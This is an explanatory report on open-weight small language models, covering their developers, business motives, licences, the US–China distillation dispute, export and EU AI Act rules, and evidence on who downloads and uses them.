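| Alibaba (China) | Online shopping and cloud computing | Qwen4 35B A3B | 300 |
| Thinking Machines Lab (US) | Customising models | Inkling 2 Mini | 300 |
| Nanbeige (China) | AI lab of a recruitment company | Nanbeige4.3-33B | 299 |
| Institute of Foundation Models (UAE) | University research | K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B | 275 |
| Meta (US) | Social media and advertising | Muse Glimmer | 268 |
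| Google (US) | Search, advertising and cloud computing | Gemma 4 31B | 253 |

Alibaba released its model on 4 December. It is level with Inkling 2 Mini here. However, 凤凰网's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, gives it a score of 25 on the firm's Intelligence Index, five points more than Inkling 2 Mini, Nanbeige4.3-33B or Qwen 3.8 27B. On that index, at least, it is the first clear improvement in small models since August.

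The Institute of Foundation Models has the best record of full openness because it published the training data and code of earlier K2 models. The companies in the table publish much less. Thinking Machines' documentation of the training data for its first model, Inkling, is so short that Willison (2026, *Inkling*) found almost nothing of interest in it.

Alibaba, Google and Meta all keep stronger models closed. Google has never released the weights of Gemini, and Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models, without weights in April 2026. Alibaba has become more restrictive. In April 2025 it released the weights of its Qwen3 models up to the 235-billion-parameter flagship. The new generation's flagship, Qwen4-Max, is available only through Alibaba's cloud (Faisal, 2026, *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*).

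Thinking Machines Lab instead delays releasing the weights of its larger models. It first offered the 594-billion-parameter Inkling 2 Small with closed weights, and promised to release them a week later if outside safety tests were complete (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026).

### Why companies give models away

A company can afford to give a model away if it earns money from something people use with it. Alibaba, for example, sells cloud computing. A developer who builds a product on a small Qwen model at home may later rent Alibaba's servers to run it for thousands of customers, or pay for Qwen4-Max when the small model isn't good enough. The developer doesn't have to rent from Alibaba, since other companies may host its open models too. Google faces the same competition, as at least eight other companies host Gemma 4 31B.

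Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning through a service called Tinker. The investor Tunguz writes in *What does a bare-bones pickup truck have in common* that the weights are free but the company charges for customisation. It has less reason than OpenAI to keep its models closed, because clients who want a customised model need one they can change. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company is concentrating on customisation rather than trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks.

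Nvidia sells chips, so almost any good open model helps its business. Its own Nemotron models give companies another reason to buy GPUs.

Releasing a free model can also hurt the supplier's competitors. If a free model is nearly as good as a paid one, the paid model's owner can't charge much more than the cost of running it. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a 2024 letter defending Meta's open releases that selling access to models was not Meta's business. Meta could therefore push down the price of AI without losing revenue, and benefit from outside developers' improvements to its models.

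Younger Chinese companies such as Moonshot have no advertising or shopping business to pay for their models. Interconnects argues that they release strong models partly to show investors and customers that they are keeping up with the frontier. In mid-2026 it predicted that these companies would be the first to run into funding difficulties, perhaps before the end of the year, and that their models would show the effects three to nine months later.

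A developer's past releases are also a weak guide to its future ones, because companies change their minds. Chatham House notes that OpenAI made openness part of its identity when it started as a non-profit, then said in 2023 that it had been wrong about openness. Mistral, a French company founded in 2023 to build open models, released Mistral Large as a closed model less than a year later. Both have since released open weights again, OpenAI with gpt-oss in August 2025 and Mistral with Large 3 that December.

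Companies are probably less likely to stop releasing small models than any other kind. A company with a flagship model can distil a small one from it at modest extra cost, and customers who need the flagship won't settle for the small model. For the same reason, companies have a motive to keep the small model clearly worse.

### What stays in the same hands

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West make the best-known case that open releases do little to spread power. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Nature, 2024), they accept that openness can bring some transparency and let people reuse and extend a model. But they argue that openness alone doesn't make the industry more competitive, because a few companies still control the resources needed to build models and reach users.

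Training a model takes large numbers of specialised chips, mostly from Nvidia, whose software makes it hard to switch to another maker's chips. Developers rarely release their training data, and preparing it takes a great deal of human labour, much of it poorly paid work labelling examples and rating answers. Free programming tools also favour their makers. Most researchers use PyTorch, which came from Meta, so Meta can easily adopt what they build. The companies with the largest cloud services, app stores and office programs can offer a model to hundreds of millions of people.

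An earlier version of the paper, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), criticized people for applying the promises of open-source software to AI. A volunteer can rewrite part of a program on an ordinary laptop, but someone who dislikes how Qwen was trained can fine-tune it and can't repeat the training. Even if Alibaba published the data, the computing for a 27-billion-parameter model would cost roughly $7 million to $14 million, depending on which GPUs the person rented.

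They also argue that companies use the language of openness to influence policy, presenting exemptions for their own products as help for small developers.

Their argument is convincing about training and competing at the frontier but weaker about running a model. A person with Qwen4 on a laptop doesn't need Alibaba's cloud, app or permission to use it, so for that person Alibaba has given up control of computing and distribution. But they still have to accept whatever knowledge, languages and biases Alibaba trained into the model, and they depend on Alibaba or a competitor for the next one.

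### A floor under access

Advocates reply that nobody can take back a released model, and that licences such as Apache 2.0 grant rights the developer can't later revoke. Even if every company stopped releasing models, people would still have the existing ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* treats this irreversibility as a danger, because a developer that finds a serious risk of misuse after release can't withdraw the model.

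Old models quickly lose value compared with the best models, which makes the floor they provide worth less. The best small models trail the frontier by about 6 to 12 months, and would trail by 18 to 24 months if nobody released a better small model for a year. At METR's latest doubling time for task length, 3.6 months, the best closed model could then complete tasks 32 to 100 times as long as the best small model could, up from about 3 to 10 times today.

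Small models overtake each other quickly too. Gemma 4 31B was one of the two leading small models in April 2026. By December, at least 11 other small open models scored higher on the Progress Index, including one with only 7 billion parameters.

But Gemma 4 still does the work it did in April just as well. Nine companies, including Google, still host it, which suggests there is still demand for it. A clinic that uses a model to find diagnoses in letters could keep using the same file for years. A programmer would notice the model's age sooner, because software libraries change after it is trained. Looking up current documentation helps, though small models don't always search when they should.

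People can also make old models more capable by training them further. Sina Weibo's researchers did this cheaply when they built VibeThinker-1.5B from one of Alibaba's 2024 models. But their later, better model learned from stronger teacher models, so this method would eventually stop producing improvements if all new models became inaccessible. Adding a lot of new knowledge would require a new base model, which a government or a group of universities could pay for if companies stopped supplying them.

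People who have an open model's file and a computer that can run it can keep using the model even if its developer stops offering it. People who rent an open model lose access when the host drops it, and have to find another host or buy hardware. Renters are still better off than people who rely on a closed model, which nobody else can offer once its developer retires it.

### What the licences allow

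A model's licence determines whether people who download it may sell a product built on it, share an adapted version or use its answers to train another model.

| Terms | Example | Main conditions | Training another model on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Qwen4 35B A3B | Pass on the licence and notices, and mark changed files | Allowed |
| MIT | DeepSeek's R1 | Pass on the licence and copyright notice | Allowed |
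| Llama 3.1 licence | Meta's Llama 3.1 | Follow Meta's use policy; get permission if the business has over 700 million monthly users | Allowed if the new model's name begins with "Llama" |
| Closed services' terms | OpenAI, Anthropic | Follow the provider's rules, which it can change | Restricted for competing models |

Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard software licences that lawyers already know. Apache is longer, mainly because it licenses the developer's relevant patents to users, who lose that licence if they sue over patents in the same work. Qwen and Thinking Machines both use Apache 2.0 for their newest small models; TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) confirms this for Thinking Machines. Google released early Gemma models under its own terms, which included a list of prohibited uses, but switched to Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4.

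Custom licences cause problems beyond their main conditions. Meta's limit of 700 million users affects only its largest rivals, but its licence for Llama 4 gives no rights to companies based in the European Union. Models from one family can also have different licences. Alibaba released most Qwen2.5 models under Apache 2.0 but allowed only non-commercial use of the 3-billion-parameter version, a convenient size for cheap laptops. An adapted model also inherits conditions from its base model. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, but the small models it made from Llama are still subject to Meta's terms.

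None of these licences requires the developer to explain how it made the model. The October 2024 definition of open source AI, which Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) describe, requires code, parameters and information about the training data. A company can therefore release a model under a genuine open-source licence even if the model doesn't meet the definition.

For people who want to make small models, the last column of the table matters most. A university may legally train a student model on a million answers from R1, but with a closed model it would have to check whether the student model counts as a competitor. OpenAI's terms have some exceptions, and Anthropic can give permission, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. These terms are contracts, so they bind the account holder but not necessarily someone else who finds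 the answers on the web.

### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of breaking such terms: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

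According to the agencies, the companies got around regional blocks by buying access from resellers known as "transfer stations", and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. They collected the models' written reasoning, and their software switched to another route when a provider blocked one. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of this data.

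China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless the next day. Its spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that China would take countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The charge of a double standard has some basis. Axios reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the final phase of training Inkling. But Moonshot had released that model for others to use and adapt, whereas the American companies restrict such use of their models.

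Some details in the advisory are doubtful. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 existed. The agencies may mean later versions of V3 and R1, but Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the period they give, which ends in mid-2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose Apache licence allows anyone to train on its answers. DeepSeek told reviewers at Nature in 2025 that it had not deliberately copied OpenAI's reasoning for R1, although its base model had learned from web pages that contained AI-written text.

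The larger disagreement is about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Interconnects takes a similar view and predicts that new rules on distillation won't decide how open and closed models compare.

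Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.03% of the 36 trillion that Alibaba collected for Qwen3, but a small amount of text can have a large effect late in training. For example, 1,000 solutions from Gemini nearly doubled a Qwen model's score on a mathematics competition. What happened when American companies made copying harder is therefore better evidence of how much Chinese labs depend on American models than the amount of text is. Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, and one source said that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). Z.AI still released a smaller update, GLM-5.4, that month. On this evidence, losing access to American models delays a Chinese lab by months but doesn't stop its work.

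Some small models learn directly from American models. AsiaOne describes a 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. Losing such material would matter most for languages with little text online. Other small models learn from their own developer's flagship, so if the flagship is late or weaker, the small model will be too. Reuters found that Chinese researchers had also worried about dependence on other models' output. In 2024 a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a Qwen model on answers from OpenAI's o1 and warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work.

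The safeguards may also affect people who aren't competing with anyone. The agencies advise American companies to look for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. A small business collecting 10,000 answers to fine-tune a model for its own invoices could look similar. If a provider altered those answers, the business might never find out why its model performed poorly.

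### The American rule on overseas datacentres

Chinese companies have had trouble buying the best Nvidia chips since the United States first restricted exports in October 2022, and some have rented them in other countries instead. A new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the agency that enforces export controls, says it is meant to stop companies getting around the restrictions through datacentres in third countries.

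Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a datacentre if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Datacentres that already do this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for most chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand unless the customer is American.

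"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, at one datacentre or several linked ones. The units come from multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the limit is:

12,000,000 / (989 × 16) ≈ 758 H100s

A Chinese company could train a small model without exceeding that limit. Training 27 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 3.4 million H100-hours, or just over six months for a company with sole use of 758 H100s. With the same chips, amount of text and efficiency, a model with 3 billion active parameters, such as Qwen4 35B A3B, would take about three weeks, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, would take about two years.

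The rule is therefore mainly a problem for the largest models. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and people familiar with the company told The Business Times that this gap could grow to a year or longer if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing. Z.AI's GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Both predictions come from unnamed sources, and the companies have an interest in how serious the rule appears.

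Alibaba matters more for small models, and it may be affected too. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that the operator Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a datacentre in Malaysia. Alibaba could probably still train small models within the limit or on chips in China, but it would have fewer strong teacher models to train them with. If it had to ration computing, it might also put paying cloud customers ahead of models it gives away.

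If Chinese companies stopped releasing small models, people would lose little at first, because other suppliers could fill much of the gap. Inkling 2 Mini matches Qwen4 35B A3B on one of Artificial Analysis's indexes and trails it by five points on the other. People would lose more over time, because competition from China gives American companies a reason to keep releasing their own small models. Interconnects expects American open models to start regaining ground in early 2027, and thinks that if one country banned strong open models, another would eventually train and release them.

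### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act puts duties on anyone who makes a model available in the EU, wherever they are based. The duties depend mainly on how much computing was used to train the model. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk".

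The usual estimate of training compute, 6 × active parameters × tokens, places some familiar models on this scale. For Inkling, the estimate uses the 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens given in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026).

| Model | Training operations | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, a research model | 1.8 × 10²¹ | Below the guidelines' threshold |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | 2.0 × 10²³ | General-purpose |
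| 27 billion parameters, 30 trillion tokens | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose |
| The first Inkling, 975 billion parameters | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk |

Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens takes almost 50 times the computing set by the lower threshold, but only about half that set by the upper one. The Act also counts computing used to generate synthetic training data. If a 72-billion-parameter model had written all 30 trillion tokens, that would add about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, for a total of 9.2 × 10²⁴, just under the upper threshold. Small models trained for longer, or on more text from large models, could soon exceed it.

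In the EU, developers of general-purpose models normally have four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties don't apply to open models unless they pose systemic risk. To qualify for this exemption, a developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. It doesn't have to publish the training data, so the EU's standard is easier to meet than the 2024 definition of open source AI.

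Apache 2.0 and MIT meet the licence condition. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or limit the number of users, so Meta's Llama terms would not qualify. A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for the model, although it may sell optional services alongside a free download, as Thinking Machines does.

Open models that pose systemic risk get no exemption. Their developers must also test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Some of these duties are hard to apply to a model that anyone can download and change. The duties don't apply to small models, but they could discourage companies from releasing the large models that serve as teachers.

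People who fine-tune a model rarely acquire any duties. The guidelines treat them as the developer of a new model only if their training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For the 27-billion-parameter example, that threshold is 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 1.1 million H100-hours. The s1 project used seven H100-hours. VibeThinker-1.5B went through much more extra training, but still used at most about a tenth of the computing that would have reached the threshold for its own base model.

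The limit can be much lower if the fine-tuner can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took. It is then a third of the general-purpose threshold, or about 23,000 H100-hours, which would cost around $47,000 at $2 an hour. Alibaba used nearly 18,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for one 8-billion-parameter model, so a start-up could reach this limit. The start-up would then be responsible only for its own changes and would, for example, have to summarise the data it added. If the original developer publishes the size of its training set, others can use the formula to estimate the computing, and this lower limit doesn't apply.

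These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The proposal did not change the computing thresholds or the exemption for open models.

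## Who uses open models and who gains from them

The Apache 2.0 license lets anyone use a model like Qwen4 35B A3B without asking permission, so not even Alibaba knows how many people do. Researchers have to work from partial records: downloads, traffic through hosting companies, scientific papers, and forums where people discuss running models at home. Supporters expect open weights to bring large benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists the "diffusion of power" among the main ones, along with outside scrutiny, research and innovation.

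### What people download

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal logs to trace 2.2 billion model downloads between June 2020 and August 2025 in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). They counted repeat downloads by the same user on the same day only once and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, leaving 851,000. For most comparisons they excluded models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running models, downloads a tiny Meta model from 2022 whenever its developers test their code.

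Before late 2022, models from Google, Meta and OpenAI made up 40% to 60% of open-model downloads, mostly small models for classifying or searching text and images. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, and thousands of people adapted it to their own artistic styles and shared the results. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than 50%, even when downloads of adapted models are counted toward the original model's developer.

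Concentration started to rise again in 2025, mainly because of two Chinese developers. Among models released in the year to August 2025, DeepSeek and Qwen had 14% of downloads. China as a whole had 17.1%, ahead of the United States with 15.8%.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the market shares (s):

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

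The index is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 when many developers have small shares. The published shares of the ten largest developers for that year give an index of about 0.05, the same as if twenty developers had equal shares. But this counts whoever uploads an adapted model as its developer. The index would probably be higher if adapted models were attributed to the companies that trained the originals.

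The developer with the most downloads on that list was lmstudio-community, with 16.4%. It converts other developers' models into compressed files for LM Studio, the program Willison used. DeepSeek's own uploads had 9.6% of downloads and Qwen's had 4.6%. Two similar groups are mlx-community, which prepares models for Apple computers, and comfy, which prepares them for image generation software. The three groups together had over 22% of downloads. The original files are often too large for ordinary computers, so people who use such computers depend on these groups as well as on Alibaba or Google.

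| Downloads from Hugging Face | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from companies | 69% | 45% | 42% | 37% |
| Models from individual users | 17% | 34% | 40% | 39% |
| Quantized models | 0% | 1% | 4% | 12% |
| Models with training data available | 79% | 59% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of parameters | 215 million | 827 million | 1.8 billion | 20.8 billion |

The average size in the last row is misleading, because the median download in 2025 had only 406 million parameters, up from 326 million in 2023. Longpre and colleagues interpret the gap between the average and the median as growing inequality between "power users", who can run models with many billions of parameters, and everyone else. But DeepSeek's R1 alone could account for most of the gap. It has 671 billion parameters and made up 2.8% of downloads of recent models, which would add almost 19 billion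 to the average.

The median isn't a good guide to the size of chatbot people run at home either, because the logs cover every kind of model. Models that generate text made up only about 20% of downloads in 2025, a smaller share than models that generate images. Still, compressed versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen were among the ten most downloaded recent models, which is some evidence that people want very small language models.

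Download figures can't measure how many people use open models or whether those people are better off, because a download means only that a person or a program fetched a file. A hosting company might download a model once and serve it to a million customers. Someone experimenting as a hobby might download twenty models and delete them within a week. Longpre and colleagues recommend using their figures for broad trends and relative popularity.

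### People who run models at home

Lee and colleagues studied r/LocalLLaMA by collecting 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to sort the posts by topic, then closely read a sample of the most discussed. Their paper describes this sample as 134 posts with 2,270 comments in one place and 124 posts with 14,813 comments in another, so its counts are approximate.

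Tinkering came up most often as a reason for running a model locally. The researcher who labelled the discussions marked 284 passages about tinkering, most of them about building tools, compared with 144 about cost and 129 about privacy. One member had a local model sort the news every morning by how interesting it was likely to be. Another wanted to understand the technology before it threatened jobs in software development.

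Members also wanted a model that stayed the same. One said unannounced changes to a hosted model had broken a working program. Others objected to the safety filters on closed models and preferred versions that refuse nothing, for writing horror stories or erotic role-play.

Members disagreed about whether running models at home saves money. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 at the cheapest hosted service. Another calculated that a new Apple laptop would have to run at full capacity for six years before it became cheaper than using an OpenAI model. Both could be right, because the first calculation leaves out the price of the computer.

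The main deterrents were difficulty and lower quality. One frustrated user asked why installing a language model should be harder than installing Firefox. Others found open models less capable in general, with poorer coverage of other languages and cultures.

A minority of members wrote most of the comments. In the larger version of the sample, 5,647 people wrote an average of 2.62 comments each, but at least half wrote only one and three-quarters wrote no more than two. The most active quarter must therefore have written at least 62% of the comments.

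This core produces things that other people can use. One member fine-tuned a model by a new method but couldn't afford to repeat it at other sizes, so others donated computing power and trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. Volunteers often released compressed models without a standard test of their quality, so other members pooled their own measurements. The developer of PocketPal, an app for running models on a phone, published its code after members showed interest. Someone who installs the app benefits from this work without visiting the forum.

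The study can't show how many such people there are, because it covers only people who chose to join a forum about local models. It also ends in January 2025, before the current small models existed.

### What people use hosted open models for

Many people use open models through a hosting company, which can count every token. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter and found that open models' share of the traffic grew to about a third by late 2025. Its authors work for OpenRouter and one of the company's investors, Andreessen Horowitz.

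Small models made up a shrinking part of that share. In the study, small models have fewer than 15 billion parameters and medium models have 15 to 70 billion, so most of the models that fit on a good graphics card count as medium. There was almost no demand for medium models until Alibaba released Qwen2.5 Coder 32B in November 2024. Both medium and large models then took traffic from small ones. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that small models are the ones people most often run themselves, so their total use may have grown even as their share of hosted traffic fell.

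Role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open models processed, and programming made up 15% to 20%. For Chinese open models, programming and other technical work made up 39% and role-play 33%. These figures come from software that classified about 0.25% of prompts by their first 1,000 characters. It classified prompts only from users who had agreed to this in return for a discount.

Counting tokens also gives more weight to people who send long texts. A programming request often contains more than 20,000 tokens of input, far more than most other requests, so the share of users who mainly role-play may be even higher than role-play's share of tokens. Role-play was the largest use of hosted open models on this platform in 2025, though people rarely mention it when they argue about the diffusion of power.

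OpenRouter's customers aren't typical either. Longpre and colleagues looked at its data but preferred download counts, because OpenRouter has a limited range of users and attracts traffic for models that no other service hosts.

### How much people overpay for closed models

People who choose closed models may be wasting money if open models are nearly as good and much cheaper. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates how much, using OpenRouter data from May to September 2025. Closed models accounted for 80% of the tokens processed and over 95% of the revenue. Open models cost about 84% less per token and scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a set of science questions. An MIT Sloan summary of the research puts the price difference at 87%.

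Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that cost more than some open model and also scored worse on benchmarks. They then calculated what users would have saved by switching:

saving = tokens × (price of closed model − price of open model)

Added up over all such models, the savings for OpenRouter's users in 2025 came to between $104 million and $146 million, or 57% to 80% of everything they spent. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, so the researchers applied a rate from within that range to an outside estimate of total spending:

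$35.1 billion × 0.707 ≈ $24.8 billion a year

With other estimates of the market's size and the savings rate, the result ranged from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. The figures leave out chatbot subscriptions, fine-tuned models and anything people run on their own computers.

The calculation assumes that benchmarks measure everything users care about, that both models use the same number of tokens for a given job, and that the rest of the market resembles OpenRouter. Nagle and Yue consider their estimate conservative because OpenRouter makes switching easy and its users should be unusually willing to try open models. They acknowledge that users may have good reasons for their choices, and describe the $24.8 billion as the value people implicitly place on things the data don't measure.

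Some open models need more tokens. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that Kimi K3 generated about 130 million tokens on Artificial Analysis's tests, roughly twice the median for other models. If an open model costs 84% less per token but generates twice as many, the saving is still 68%, so the extra tokens explain only a small part of the puzzle.

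The assumption about benchmarks is weaker. Open models trail closed ones by about twice as long on private tests as on public ones, so an open model that matches a closed one on GPQA may still do worse at a customer's actual work. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* similarly argues that public benchmarks miss many of the most impressive improvements in leading closed models. So some of the $24.8 billion probably paid for better results.

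For many users the saving is also too small to matter. Taboga gives the average prices in Nagle and Yue's data as $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. A programmer who uses a million tokens on a job would save $1.63 by choosing the open model. At $50 an hour, that is about two minutes' pay, so fixing a single extra mistake could cancel the saving. A company that processes a billion tokens a day would save about $600,000 a year, so it has far more reason to switch.

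Taboga adds that customers usually buy a complete service. A coding agent such as Claude Code comes with software that manages the model, and users have already connected it to their other tools. Banks, hospitals and public bodies often need a supplier that will sign a contract and accept liability, and downloading a model doesn't give them one. Some also distrust Chinese models. Nagle and Yue couldn't separate these explanations.

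OpenRouter's customers have since moved towards cheaper models. Taboga's figures cover the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All tokens on OpenRouter | Closed models of the four labs | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

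Some of the remaining traffic goes to other companies' closed models. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* puts open-weight models at 69.1% of the traffic that he could classify. Even so, most of the reluctance that Nagle and Yue found had disappeared from this platform within a year. The four labs' traffic still nearly tripled in the six months when their share fell most. They may also have kept most of the spending, since at average 2025 prices their 23% of the tokens would bring in about 70% of it.

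### Researchers

Scientific papers give a better record of who chooses open models, because authors normally name the model they used. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models in the research itself. He focused on papers that used a single family of models, since papers that compare many models routinely include open ones.

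In 2023, 80.9% of these single-family papers used OpenAI's GPT models. By the first half of 2026, that share had fallen to 44.2%, while 44.0% used an open-weight family. Half of the papers with open-weight models used Qwen. The share using Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026.

After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin found that about 52% of papers from Chinese institutions used an open-weight model in 2026, compared with 28% of papers with no visible link to China. The whole difference came from Chinese models. Papers from Chinese institutions were slightly less likely than the others to use an open model from outside China, so a general preference for openness can't explain the result.

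Dunivin couldn't identify the researchers' motives, but access may be one. American companies block their services in China, so a researcher there may find it much easier to use Qwen than GPT. An open model then replaces a service that the researcher can hardly get, which is a larger gain than a lower price. Qwen may also work better in Chinese.

The study has no data on budgets, so it can't show whether open models help poorly funded researchers more than others, but its own method is an example of how they could. Dunivin had to decide which of 3.6 million mentions of model names referred to models that authors had used. He had a DeepSeek model label 1,500 passages, then trained SciBERT, an open model with only about 110 million parameters, to label the rest. SciBERT's F1 score was 0.93, close to DeepSeek's 0.94 against labels made by hand, although the two tests used different passages.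 SciBERT is small enough to run on an old gaming graphics card. The project also relied on a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, to compile the list of model names.

Open models also make research easier to check, because other researchers can rerun an experiment on the same model file years later. Without the training data, though, they may not be able to find out why the model behaved as it did.

### Start-ups

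The best documented case among start-ups is Lindy, which sells AI assistants. It reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars (Taboga). The case shows that switching is feasible when the bill is large enough, but not how it affected the quality of Lindy's product or how Lindy did compared with similar companies that stayed with Claude. DeepSeek's main models are far too big to run on a laptop, so the saving is evidence about cheap open models in general rather than small ones.

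Large companies may save more with open models than start-ups do. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) argues that whether open models are cheaper overall depends on an organisation's skills and experience, and that larger corporations can generally cover the overheads and save substantially. A company that runs its own model needs people to install, test and fix it, which could occupy one person in a company of three. Hosting companies take on most of this work, which helps explain why start-ups rent open models.

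Open models also create a market for small suppliers. Lee and colleagues found members of r/LocalLLaMA who sold fine-tuned models or installed local ones for businesses. Interconnects predicts that businesses built around open models will eventually capture far more value in total than the leading closed labs, but that many companies will share it. No study yet seems to have compared the survival or growth of start-ups using open and closed models.

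### Speakers of less-served languages

Speakers of a language with little commercial value can't expect OpenAI or Google to prioritize it, but they can adapt an open model themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review supported by about 30 countries, gives this as an example of what openness allows.

AI Singapore, a government-backed research programme, has adapted open models to Southeast Asian languages. It trained the first of its SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023, then built later versions on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Building on these models let it spend its money on text in Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and other regional languages, because the larger companies had already paid for the general training. But the programme is well funded, so its success doesn't mean that a few volunteers could do the same for a language with little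 written text.

Open models don't automatically serve such languages well. A Finnish speaker on r/LocalLLaMA complained that the only open model good at Finnish had over 300 billion parameters. The small Qwen3 model that did well on Finnish patient records came out later, but that task only required finding facts in documents.

A fair test would compare an adapted open model with the best closed model on the same tasks, and then check which one speakers use. Closed models have improved in many languages too, and Lee and colleagues found that some forum members preferred them for this reason. The advantage of an open model may then be that a community can control it, for example by choosing the dialect and the texts it learns from, even if the closed model writes better sentences.

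### People in poorer countries

The strongest claims concern poorer countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that without open models, communities in low-resource regions risk being excluded from AI's benefits. It says open weights are critical for most of the world to take part in developing AI, because leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

There is much less evidence that these communities have benefited. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models and had to reason from related fields. They cite one estimate that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the European Union's economy, and another that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2% to countries' economic output. Neither estimate covers AI models, which need much more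 expensive hardware than most open-source software, and the first covers only rich and middle-income European countries.

Their most direct evidence comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It had nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, 98% more than the year before, and the number of contributors from Africa, Asia and Latin America rose sharply. GitHub attributes this indirectly to the availability of open AI tools. But programmers can also build an open project around a closed model, and the number of programmers in these regions may have been growing anyway. Comparing these projects with similar ones that don't use AI would help separate these causes.

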